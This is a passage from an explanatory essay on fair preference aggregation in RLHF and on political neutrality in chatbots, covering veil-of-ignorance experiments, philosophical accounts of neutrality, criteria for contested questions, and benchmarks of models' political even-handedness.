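Researchers have since tested compromises between serving the average and serving the worst-off group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, kept different patterns of preference separate when training the reward model. In a small, artificial setting without noise, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. *APPA* (2026) adjusts the groups' weights during training. In a test with a small Llama model, its average alignment score was 0.499 and its lowest group score was 0.285, compared with 0.434 and 0.294 under a rule that favors the worst-off group. Few people would give up 0.065 of the average to raise the lowest score by 0.009, unless they thought the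 worst-served group had absolute priority.

The maximin choice depends on who counts as a group. Suppose that a sixth of group A gets only 6 points from Y and 2 from Z, while the group's averages stay at 8 and 5. If the developer treats these people as a third group, maximin switches from Z to Y because Z now leaves a group with only 2 points, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The weighted average has the advantage of staying the same however people are divided, but only because it doesn't take into account who gets what.

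Demographic groups are easy to name but often a poor guide to preferences. Groups inferred from the data fit preferences better, but users may not know which one they belong to and so can't complain on its behalf. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid groups altogether. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a cautious developer can train on the low end of the range, which gives weight to whoever likes the answer least. They tried this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their reward model preferred an unsafe answer on 13% of prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, but was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness.

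### One answer for everyone?

Much of the conflict disappears if different people can get different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a training method for chatbots that know something about their users. It learns one policy whose answers depend on the user's groups. For every group on a list, it guarantees a distortion of at most D relative to the best single policy for that group. The groups can overlap, so one user might be a woman, a pensioner and a nurse. The developer must draw up the list in advance. Each user needs to make only one comparison, but the smaller the smallest group is, the more comparisons the method needs in total.

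In a test of the method on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of what its best single choice would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

Coffee is an easy case, because nobody is worse off when a stranger drinks a different kind. Personalized answers also work well for the length of a summary, but not for its content if the chatbot tells conservatives and liberals different things about abortion because each group rated those things highly. Brodkey and colleagues measure people's satisfaction with their answers, but people may be very satisfied with a slanted summary.

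When everyone must share one policy, a developer could give each group influence in proportion to its size. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several reward models whose combined choices match how the annotators were split, so a chatbot can pick one at random to use. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* gives a philosophical argument for using chance, based on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength.

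A lottery works best when no compromise is available. Suppose the developer follows X with a probability of 60% and Z with a probability of 40%, so that each group's favourite policy has a chance proportional to the group's size. Group A can then expect 8 points and group B 2.4. Policy Y, the compromise, also gives A 8 points but gives B 3.5.

### Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance

People tend to prefer whichever rule benefits them, so members of A would probably vote for the average and members of B for maximin. To remove this bias, John Rawls proposed that we choose principles for society from behind an imagined "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position we will have in it. He thought people would then give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average, since they could turn out to be anyone. Behind the veil, someone with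 a 60% chance of being in A expects 6.4 points from X, so Harsanyi's argument leads to X, while Rawls's leads to Z.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the veil of ignorance on 2,508 people in five studies. Each participant joined a group of four, in which the other three players were in fact computer programs. The players harvested trees for a bonus, each in their own field, with an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible, mostly in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Participants in one condition chose before learning which field was theirs, and those in the other chose afterwards.

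Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the second study, with 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field chose this, about 72% of those behind the veil would.

The team then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33% of those who had known their field.

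Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for less than 3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fair" is a natural way to justify helping the disadvantaged. In the fourth study, the veil still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were programs, so they had no other people to treat fairly. In the fifth, the team replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect of the veil, so the wording of the descriptions may explain part of the effect in the earlier studies.

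The experiment also avoids the hardest problems of combining preferences. Everyone wanted trees, which are easy to count and compare between people. Participants could choose between only two principles, so nobody could pick a compromise like Y. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles. The results support using a veil of ignorance to remove self-interest from the choice of a rule, but they don't show that maximin is the right rule for a chatbot, whose users disagree about what would be good for them.

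### Are preferences the right input?

Some preferences should arguably not count at all. Suppose an annotator doesn't want Muslims to get good advice, so he marks down a helpful answer to a user named Yusuf. Ronald Dworkin called wishes about what other people should get "external preferences", and argued that counting them gives some people's interests extra weight at the expense of others'. A reward model can't distinguish this annotator's rating from that of someone who found the answer too long. Rules that give more weight to stronger feelings may make things worse, because bigots can feel very strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

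In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular goals for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to the people affected. They argue that models should instead follow principles that result from a fair process, and they describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

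Unlike a preference, a claim needs a reason that others can be expected to accept. The low-income students have a claim to hear about grants, since they may not be able to afford college without them. The other students' wish to skip a paragraph gives them a much weaker claim, even though more people share it. The annotator who wants Muslims to get worse advice has no claim, because he couldn't justify this to Yusuf. People who never rated an answer, such as the landlord whose tenant asks a chatbot for help, can also have claims.

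This explains better than any voting rule why the chatbot in the Pell Grant example goes wrong. But people also disagree about which claims are strong and which processes are fair. An opponent of abortion, for example, will say that the fetus has the strongest claim. Gabriel and Keeling can reply that people who disagree about an outcome may still accept a procedure, as the losers of an election usually do. That procedure still has to combine what people say, which means choosing again between the average, the Nash product and maximin, this time to combine views about principles. Hollender and Kraiczy show that even agreed principles can conflict over a particular answer, and that a badly fitted reward model can then violate all of them at once.

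Claims are most useful for deciding what goes into the vote. A developer could exclude judgements that nobody could justify to the people they affect, and protect a few answers, such as information about grants, from being outvoted. An ordinary voting rule is good enough for much of the rest, including how long Yusuf's summary should be.

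## Can a model be neutral on contested questions?

Few people would want raters to vote on which side Yusuf's summary of the abortion debate takes, and most developers would prefer that it take no side. Political philosophers have long argued about whether governments can avoid taking sides, and much of that argument also applies to chatbots.

### Procedure, aim and effect

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) distinguished three ways a state could be neutral between its citizens' views of the good life. It is neutral in procedure if it decides by rules that people can accept without sharing any one of those views, such as hearing every side and applying the same standards to each. It is neutral in aim if it does not set out to favour any view, and neutral in effect if nothing it does makes people more likely to adopt one view than another. Rawls thought a just state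 could be neutral in aim, but that aiming for neutral effects was futile because lasting institutions always make some ways of life easier to pass on than others.

Suppose a chatbot gives everyone who asks the same accurate instructions for registering to vote, and its developer does not want to help either party. If most of the people who ask are young, and young people mostly prefer one party, that party gains votes. The answer is neutral in procedure and aim but not in effect. To make it neutral in effect, the developer would have to give young people worse instructions or seek out older people to help, and either would mean giving up the neutral procedure.

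A policy can have a neutral justification and still aim to favour one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a state that promotes one religion because doing so keeps the peace. People of any faith can value peace, but the state is still favouring one religion. Similarly, a company that slanted its chatbot's answers to avoid a boycott would be favouring one side for a neutral reason.

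Joseph Raz used a stricter definition in *The morality of freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), the definition counts someone as neutral between two parties only if he helps or hinders them equally and does so because the effect on them is equal. Raz called equal treatment that comes about for other reasons "by-product neutrality". This may be the only kind we can test for in a language model, since comparing the model's answers is much easier than establishing its reasons.

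Raz also distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which requires equal help in everything relevant to a conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict. A country that sells weapons to one side in a war violates both, while a country that only keeps selling that side food violates just comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality is the more realistic goal for a chatbot. It can write equally good speeches for two campaigns, but comprehensive neutrality would also require it to work out which campaign gains more from its help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

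### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral in politics, partly for philosophical reasons and partly for technical ones.

Fisher and colleagues point out that the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa cites a stronger version from Michael Perry, who held that nobody can justify neutral politics neutrally, since theocrats and Stalinists reject it altogether. Perry is right, but his argument only rules out neutrality between all possible views. A football referee can be neutral between the teams even though she is not neutral about whether players should follow the rules. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

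They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate position between left and right is a position too. Iwasa gives a numerical version of this argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is five units from what each wants. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, the state now favours her, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that the state could get closer to neutrality by providing 1,000 units. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are almost equal in proportion, but everyone would be unhappy.

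The argument against equating neutrality with the midpoint is a good one, and it matters when a model has to name a single figure, such as the share of a budget that should go to schools. It does not apply to a summary, which can describe three positions without choosing a point between them. On some subjects a midpoint would not make sense. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of abortion, where people start from incompatible values and often have no principled middle ground. They criticise chatbots that try to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on such a scale after a short conversation may have reconsidered or may only have tired of arguing.

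The claim that silence favours the stronger side is harder to assess. Iwasa discusses an example by Alan Montefiore in which two quarrelling children each ask their father to take their side. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Raz thought the father would be neutral but unfair to the weaker child. Fisher and colleagues would say he is not neutral, because his inaction favours the stronger child.

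The two descriptions use different baselines. The father's silence changes nothing compared with his being out, but it helps the older child compared with an even contest. Raz illustrated the same problem with the example of Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful that only one side lacked. Most people would say that starting to supply it would have broken Uruguay's neutrality, but if failing to help counts as hindering, withholding it was not neutral either.

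Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations set the baseline. Neither country had counted on Uruguay when it went to war, so Uruguay hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that expectations vary from person to person. This objection is weaker for chatbots, because a developer can publish what its chatbot will do and then keep to it. If everyone knows that the chatbot never endorses candidates, neither campaign loses anything by its silence, but a chatbot that writes speeches for every candidate except one hinders the candidate it leaves out.

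The reason someone stays silent also matters. During the Second World War, George Orwell called pacifism "objectively pro-Fascist", arguing that anyone who hampers one side's war effort helps the other. *Neutral Is Not Evil* recounts that he later took this back, partly because ignoring people's motives makes it harder to predict what they will do. A chatbot that declines on principle to endorse the weaker candidate will also decline to endorse the stronger one, but a chatbot that its developer built to protect the incumbent may endorse the incumbent.

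Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. But researchers can measure how a model's answers affect opinion with randomised experiments, and test its procedure by giving it the same task from opposing sides.

Bias in the training data and in the people who rate answers makes it difficult, but not impossible, for a model to be neutral. Models also answer partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. If these slanted answers favour each side equally often, the model is inconsistent rather than partial.

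Together, these arguments rule out an answer that is neutral between all possible views, or whose effects are neutral by every baseline. A model could still be neutral in aim and procedure between a stated set of views, which is probably all that most people who ask for neutrality want.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues respond to their own argument by proposing that developers approximate neutrality, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, though Raz's own section heading refers only to the impossibility of "strict" political neutrality. Either way, we can compare degrees of neutrality only once we have chosen what to measure. One answer may give two sides more equal space than another answer does and still move more readers towards one side. Which answer is more neutral depends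 on how much we care about effect compared with procedure.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend keeping several conflicting measures, because each captures something that some people mean by neutrality. This is sensible advice for testing a model, but the developer still has to decide how the model should answer when the measures conflict.

Even the same measure of neutrality may give different results for one model depending on the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the prompt's language affected measured neutrality roughly five times as much as the choice of model did. Almost all of this effect depended on the topic, so two languages that produced different answers on one issue could produce similar ones on another. A developer therefore could not correct the effect with one adjustment for each language. The models all received the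 same translations, so some of the effect may come from how the translators worded the questions.

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to one system's overall behaviour, and one to all the AI systems people use.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help and may miss important information, such as what his rights are |
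| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | The reply can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all the reasonable views | Answers are long, someone has to define "reasonable", and weak views may look strong |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The answer can still sway people |
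| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot tailor its answers, and may be slanted in the same way for everyone |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different slants | Users may be confused, and some views may lack the money to build a system |

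The team rates each technique on five qualities, including fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. They use the fairness rating to judge how close a technique comes to true neutrality, and they rate output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency as failing on it. Labeling a slant is honest, and users may enjoy having their views mirrored, but neither makes a model less partial. In the team's earlier budget experiment, noticing a slant did not protect people from it.

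To make systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They acknowledge that a government in charge of the labels could use them to press developers to favour the ruling party.

Some of their formal definitions are too easy to satisfy. An answer counts as avoidance if it is far enough in meaning from a direct answer, so a recipe for onion soup would qualify. For diversity, let M_i(x) be system i's answer to prompt x. The ecosystem is approximately neutral if

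Var({M_i(x)}) > k

where k is a chosen threshold. Ten systems spread out between the centre and the far left could satisfy this without including a single conservative one. Diversity also works only if people know which way each system leans. Many readers know this about their newspapers, but few users know it about their chatbots.

Suppose Yusuf asks whether his state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. A model that refuses to answer treats both sides alike, as long as it would also refuse a question about lowering the wage. But Yusuf learns nothing, which matters if he is about to vote on the proposal.

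A model might avoid a contested question about the minimum wage by saying only that the wage is currently $12. Fisher and colleagues use a similar example about school budgets and warn that users may take a bare statement of the current figure as an endorsement of it.

A pluralistic answer could explain that the increase would raise many people's pay, that some employers might cut jobs or hours, and that economists disagree about how large those cuts would be. This is the most useful of the three replies because it helps Yusuf decide for himself. The model still has to judge whether to include some libertarians' view that there should be no minimum wage. Pluralism works less well for a question such as who the best president is, because there are too many possible answers to balance. For such questions, Fisher and colleagues prefer avoidance or partial information.

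In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o gave a pluralistic answer to 99.3% of questions about political opinions. The models had more trouble with questions that call for a direct answer. On questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives 69% of the time and answered directly only 8% of the time. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the answers and the people who checked a small sample reported 75% agreement. Even so, it is clearly a mistake for a model to treat basic human rights as an open question.

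### Which questions are open?

Teachers also have to decide which issues to present as controversial and which as settled, and philosophers of education have proposed several criteria for doing so.

The simplest criterion for calling a question controversial is that people disagree about it. A poll can establish this, but anyone could then make a fact controversial by denying it. Robert Dearden rejected the criterion for this reason in 1981. He proposed that a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Michael Hand defended Dearden's criterion in 2008 and applied it to morality as well as to facts. He argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is not wrong, even though many parents disagree, because the arguments that it is wrong fail.

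A third option is to treat a question as open if reasonable people disagree about it. This resembles Dearden's criterion but can give different results, because reasonable people can be mistaken. Someone may honestly and carefully weigh everything she has read but never come across the decisive argument. Political philosophers face a similar choice about state neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of its defenders apply it wherever reasonable people disagree about the good life, while Steven Wall's narrower version applies only between ideals that reason cannot rank.

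The criteria give different results for different questions:

| Question | Do people disagree? | Do reasonable, informed people disagree? | Do the evidence and arguments leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Should the minimum wage be $15? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Does a fetus have the moral status of a person? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

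A model should say plainly that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, because the evidence is clear. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on more than 650,000 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the vaccine. If someone asks more broadly whether vaccines are safe, the model should also mention real side effects, such as the rare heart inflammation that some Covid vaccines cause, mostly in young men.

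Deferring to official bodies would be a poor substitute for looking at the evidence. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, although no new study had overturned the earlier studies that found no link.

The minimum wage question mixes facts with values. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that raising the federal minimum to $15 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Economists who follow David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania expect smaller losses. A model should report this range of estimates and leave out claims that hardly any economist would defend, such as that no increase could ever eliminate a job. Even if the estimates were perfect, Yusuf would still have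 to decide how many lost jobs he would accept in exchange for less poverty. The model should describe that trade-off and leave the choice to him.

No experiment could settle the moral status of the fetus. By Dearden and Hand's criterion, the question is open only if neither side has a decisive argument, but many people on each side think they have one. A model that used this criterion would have to take a position on abortion before deciding whether to be neutral about it. The model could more easily recognise that thoughtful, informed people hold both views. Dearden and Hand's criterion therefore seems best for factual questions, and reasonable disagreement seems best as the test for moral ones.

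Many educated people defended slavery in 1850, so a model that followed the criterion of reasonable disagreement at the time might have presented slavery as an open question. Developers who use this criterion today risk making a similar mistake about some practice that later generations will condemn. But they would also risk serious mistakes if they let a model settle moral questions by its own judgement.

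Current models do not seem to apply any of these criteria consistently. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that models mostly followed an instruction to answer yes or no, but tended to give balanced replies about abortion and LGBT rights instead. This suggests that developers have trained them to be careful with certain topics. Hand would probably accept balanced replies about abortion but object to some of those about LGBT rights.

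Developers can also use more than one criterion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart, based on interviews with senior experts, that sorts prompts by type and then applies different editorial rules to each type. Each rule comes with examples of passing and failing answers. This makes the judgements easier to reproduce, but the rules closely resemble the norms of government agencies and major news outlets. People who distrust those institutions may not accept their idea of neutrality either.

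### Due weight and due impartiality

A model that presents several views also has to divide the space among them. Wikipedia's rule of due weight gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, however popular it is with the public. A general article may omit views that only a tiny minority holds. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses a similar standard to compare Wikipedia with xAI's online encyclopedia. The paper defines a neutral article as one that presents all significant views fairly and proportionally and does not exaggerate fringe ones.

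The BBC's standard is due impartiality, which means impartiality adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and the audience's likely expectations. Its guidelines do not require absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles. In 2018, after years of criticism for treating climate change as an even debate, the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include people who deny it for balance.

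The two rules give similar results on vaccines, because neither would give much room to the theory that vaccines cause autism. The rules would probably give different results on abortion. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about four in five considered abortion in the first trimester permissible, whereas the American public is much more evenly divided. If a model treated philosophers as its reliable sources, opponents of abortion would get less than a fifth of Yusuf's summary. A BBC editor would probably give the two sides similar time.

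Weighting views by expert opinion makes sense when experts are more likely than other people to be right, as doctors are on vaccine safety. Philosophers know the arguments about abortion better than most people, but it is doubtful that this makes their majority view a good guide to the right answer. Giving the views roughly equal space in Yusuf's summary seems fairer, with a sentence on how opinion divides.

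An important advantage of due weight for chatbots is that people can check it against sources. Wikipedia's readers can cite sources to challenge how much room a view gets, and editors discuss these challenges in public. The BBC relies more on editorial judgement, but its audience can complain to the BBC and then to a regulator. Someone who gets a lopsided answer from a chatbot usually has neither option, so it would help if the model explained how it weighted the views.

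### Neutral writers, partisan judges

A model that writes balanced answers may not stay balanced in other roles. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models as writers, judges and debaters on questions that people disagree about, including 100 debate topics from ProCon.org.

As writers, the models could answer yes or no, or remain neutral. As pairwise judges, they compared a short argument for each side and could declare a tie. As pointwise judges, they scored each argument separately, and the researchers counted equal scores as neutral. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of neutral results on the ProCon topics.

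| Model | Writer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0.3 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0.3 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

The reported neutrality scores are high partly because the prompt offered neutrality as an option. When GPT-4o answered the ProCon questions without that option, the share of its answers that were neutral fell from 94% to 78%. On another set of questions, including whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, it fell from 85% to 31%. People rarely tell a chatbot that it may stay neutral, so the lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

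The judges' scores are harder to interpret. A judge can prefer an argument for its quality without agreeing with it, and Radharapu and colleagues told the judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. When they replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o as a pairwise judge declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon topics because it rated both answers equally poor. Its verdicts may therefore mainly reflect the quality of the writing. To show that a judge is partisan, researchers would have to find that it still favours one side when the arguments are equally good.

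A model that gives users balanced answers on contested questions may still favour one side when it judges arguments about them. This is worth testing, because developers increasingly use models as judges to produce the comparisons that train other models. If a judge regularly prefers arguments for one side, the trained model will learn to favour that side.

There is also some evidence that newer judge models are skewed in how they score balance. In a calibration test for *PoliticsBench* (2026), Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer. They clearly distinguished the three, but did not place the balanced answer exactly at the centre, and they penalised the right-leaning one heavily. The judges' scores agreed closely throughout the study, but that does not rule out a shared bias.

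Giving judges an explicit definition of neutrality may not help much. In the comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, removing the definition from the prompt left 86% of the judges' ratings unchanged on a sample of articles. The judges may have already been applying a similar definition, or may have largely ignored the one in the prompt.

### Should a model try to be neutral?

Critics of neutrality worry about false balance, which misleads people about the evidence. This is a good reason to apply neutrality only to open questions, and some models seem able to do so under pressure. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three models resorted to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. One, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often. That is better than giving in, but a sceptic may find it less persuasive than a calm explanation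 of the evidence.

Neutrality can also favour the status quo. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), language models leaned left on a questionnaire with 75 questions about Swiss policy, but when they voted on actual Swiss referendums, they were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A test that measured only left-right preference would have missed this bias against change.

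A model should describe the drawbacks of keeping a law as carefully as the drawbacks of changing it. In the minimum wage example, Yusuf should learn how $12 an hour affects the people who earn it, as well as how $15 might affect employers. This does not require models to support more reforms, because some proposals are bad.

A more serious moral objection is that neutrality can be an excuse for failing to oppose injustice. Desmond Tutu said that if an elephant has its foot on a mouse's tail and you say you are neutral, the mouse will not appreciate your neutrality. Some critics draw a similar conclusion about language models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, mentions the argument that models' left-leaning tendency needs no correction because it comes from training them to be helpful, harmless and honest.

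Tutu's point is convincing when one party is plainly wronging another, and a model should not be neutral about slavery. But people who disagree about abortion also disagree about who is being wronged. Opponents think the victim is the fetus, while supporters of abortion rights think it is the woman who has to continue an unwanted pregnancy. The argument about harmlessness has the same flaw, because people who disagree about politics often disagree about what is harmful.

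Defenders of neutrality argue that it respects people as rational agents who can make up their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an obvious reply, that giving people honest reasons for a view also respects their ability to reason. Someone who openly tells a friend why she opposes abortion does not insult that friend. So respect for autonomy rules out a hidden slant, but it does not show that a chatbot may never state an opinion.

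Hohnen-Ford and colleagues draw on John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even a false view helps us understand why we hold our own. His argument supports helping people understand the views they reject, but a model can provide these benefits only if it presents each side's case as its best defenders would.

Trust is a more practical reason for neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a reputation for bias makes a chatbot worse at correcting misconceptions. A chatbot that stays out of the abortion debate may therefore have a better chance of convincing an opponent of abortion that vaccines are safe.

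The strongest reason for a popular chatbot to be neutral is its reach. A chatbot lacks the power to coerce people, which is the basis of many objections to a partisan state. But if a newspaper columnist is wrong about abortion, other columnists will say so, whereas most of a chatbot's millions of users will hear no reply unless the chatbot provides one.

Balanced answers only partly solve this problem, because the developer still decides for all those users which questions are open. Treating a question as settled may influence public debate more than any slant in how a model summarises the arguments. Developers could publish their criteria, with examples, so people can challenge them. They could also ask people on opposing sides whether they approve of the model's answers, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) does.

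## How is political even-handedness tested?

Users can hold a developer to its published criteria only if someone tests what the model writes. Early tests gave language models the questionnaires people take to find out where they stand politically. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built tests that grade the essays, explanations and arguments a model writes, and other researchers have extended this approach to more languages, countries and parties.

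### Why questionnaires fell out of favour

The Political Compass is a popular online test in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". It places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reviews studies that gave chatbots such questionnaires in English and generally found them left-leaning.

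The Political Compass has no neutral option, so a chatbot that would normally describe both sides has to pick one. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), multiple-choice tests also cover only a small part of everyday use. A model's answer to a test question about marriage law may be a poor guide to how it would help someone write an essay on the subject. The models in Barmettler's Swiss study, for example, leaned further left on the questionnaire than in their referendum votes.

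Small changes in phrasing can also alter a model's answers, as three research teams cited by Lerner and Yvon independently found. For example, asking whether it agrees or disagrees can produce a different answer from asking whether it disagrees or agrees.

Adding a neutral option helps less than one might hope. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, put questions on 20 subjects to ten models, which could also answer "neutral" or refuse. On subjects with two opposing sides, they gave each answer a value p between −1, for strong support of one side, and 1, for strong support of the other. They then ignored the sign and took the average:

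non-neutrality = average of |p|

GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered straight away and 0.64 when the researchers told it to reason first. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.79 to 0.69 with the same instruction. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how the researchers prompt it.

Kour and colleagues also warn that newer versions were less neutral than older ones. When answering directly, for example, DeepSeek 3 scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 2.5 scored 0.51, where a higher score means less neutral. But their index counts a refusal as perfectly neutral and any firm answer as a fault, even when the question has a settled answer. One item asks whether the model is concerned about AI systems using its personal data, and it is unclear how a fair-minded chatbot should answer.

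### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a paired-prompt test, which gives a model the same task from two opposing political perspectives and compares the two answers. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts cover nine types of task and 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, telling funny stories and explaining what research supports a position.

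Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, is the share of pairs of answers in which both sides got similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points scores poorly. The other two measures are the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views and the share of requests that the tested model refuses.

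| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four models roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable, because Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with OpenAI's own instructions, and Gemini's 97% is more impressive because it was also tested without any.

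The other scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. A higher rate is not always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include opposing views. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Because a Claude model was grading Claude, Anthropic repeated part of the work with other graders. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on about 92%. People who graded pairs in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models' agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score is about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

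The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that staff read the disputed answers from a sample of 250 prompts and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair even though one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. GPT-5 had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had better evidence and a clearer structure. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Claude's reading fits the definition better, since a user who asks for an argument and is told only that the issue is complex has received less help. Still, Llama 4's 66% score partly reflects how strict the grader was.

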